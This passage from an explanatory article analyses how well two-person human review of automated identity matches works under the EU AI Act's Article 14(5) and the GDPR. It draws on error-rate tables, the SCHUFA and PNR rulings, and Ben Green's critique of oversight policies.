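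| Who reviews the match | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 21% | 67% | 76% |
| Two people, independent errors | 4% | 45% | 91% |
| Two people, both misled by hard pairs | 8% | 50% | 86% |
| The same, but the second often follows the first | 15% | 59% | 80% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second person removes about four-fifths of the false matches that the first would have confirmed. In the last row, the second person removes less than a third. An organisation could comply with the wording of Article 14(5) and pay the same wages in both cases, so how it keeps the two reviewers apart matters a great deal.

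A third reviewer could reduce the loss of true matches. The Act requires at least two people to confirm an identification, and it doesn't seem to forbid asking a third when the first two disagree. If reviewers' errors were independent, at least two of the three would accept about 11% of false matches and 75% of true ones, both better than a single reviewer. With the mixture of easy and hard pairs, however, the figures would be 18% and 69%, so the two extra reviewers would help very little. Adding reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes can't replace a different kind of evidence, such as a document or a record of where the person was.

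### When a person merely endorses the result

Both laws assume that the reviewer makes a real decision. Reviewers who approve whatever the computer produces are also a problem under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid this rule by having a clerk approve every result. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

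The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a bank that refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies matches might be making automated decisions if its customers nearly always act on them. But the court didn't say how often a person has to depart from the computer's answer. The GDPR also doesn't cover police investigations, which come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

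Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, doubts that legal duties of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

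The PNR ruling gives some support to this second objection. The court knew that reviewers rejected most hits, and it upheld the system largely because people would check them. Its figures showed how many hits were rejected, but not how often the reviewers were right.

But the reviewers clearly rejected some matches. Without them, the police would have received another 4,800 names for every million passengers in 2019. Roseville's dispatchers also seem to have caught every misread plate before it led to a stop. People can do this work well when they have something definite to check, such as a passport number or the characters on a plate. Green's first objection applies better to close lookalikes, where the reviewer has only two similar faces to compare.

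His remedy is to make an agency justify its use of the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply to remove the reviewers. The public would then accept or reject the plan. For Article 14(5), an agency could give pairs of reviewers known false matches from the system it intends to buy, and publish the share that both reviewers confirm.
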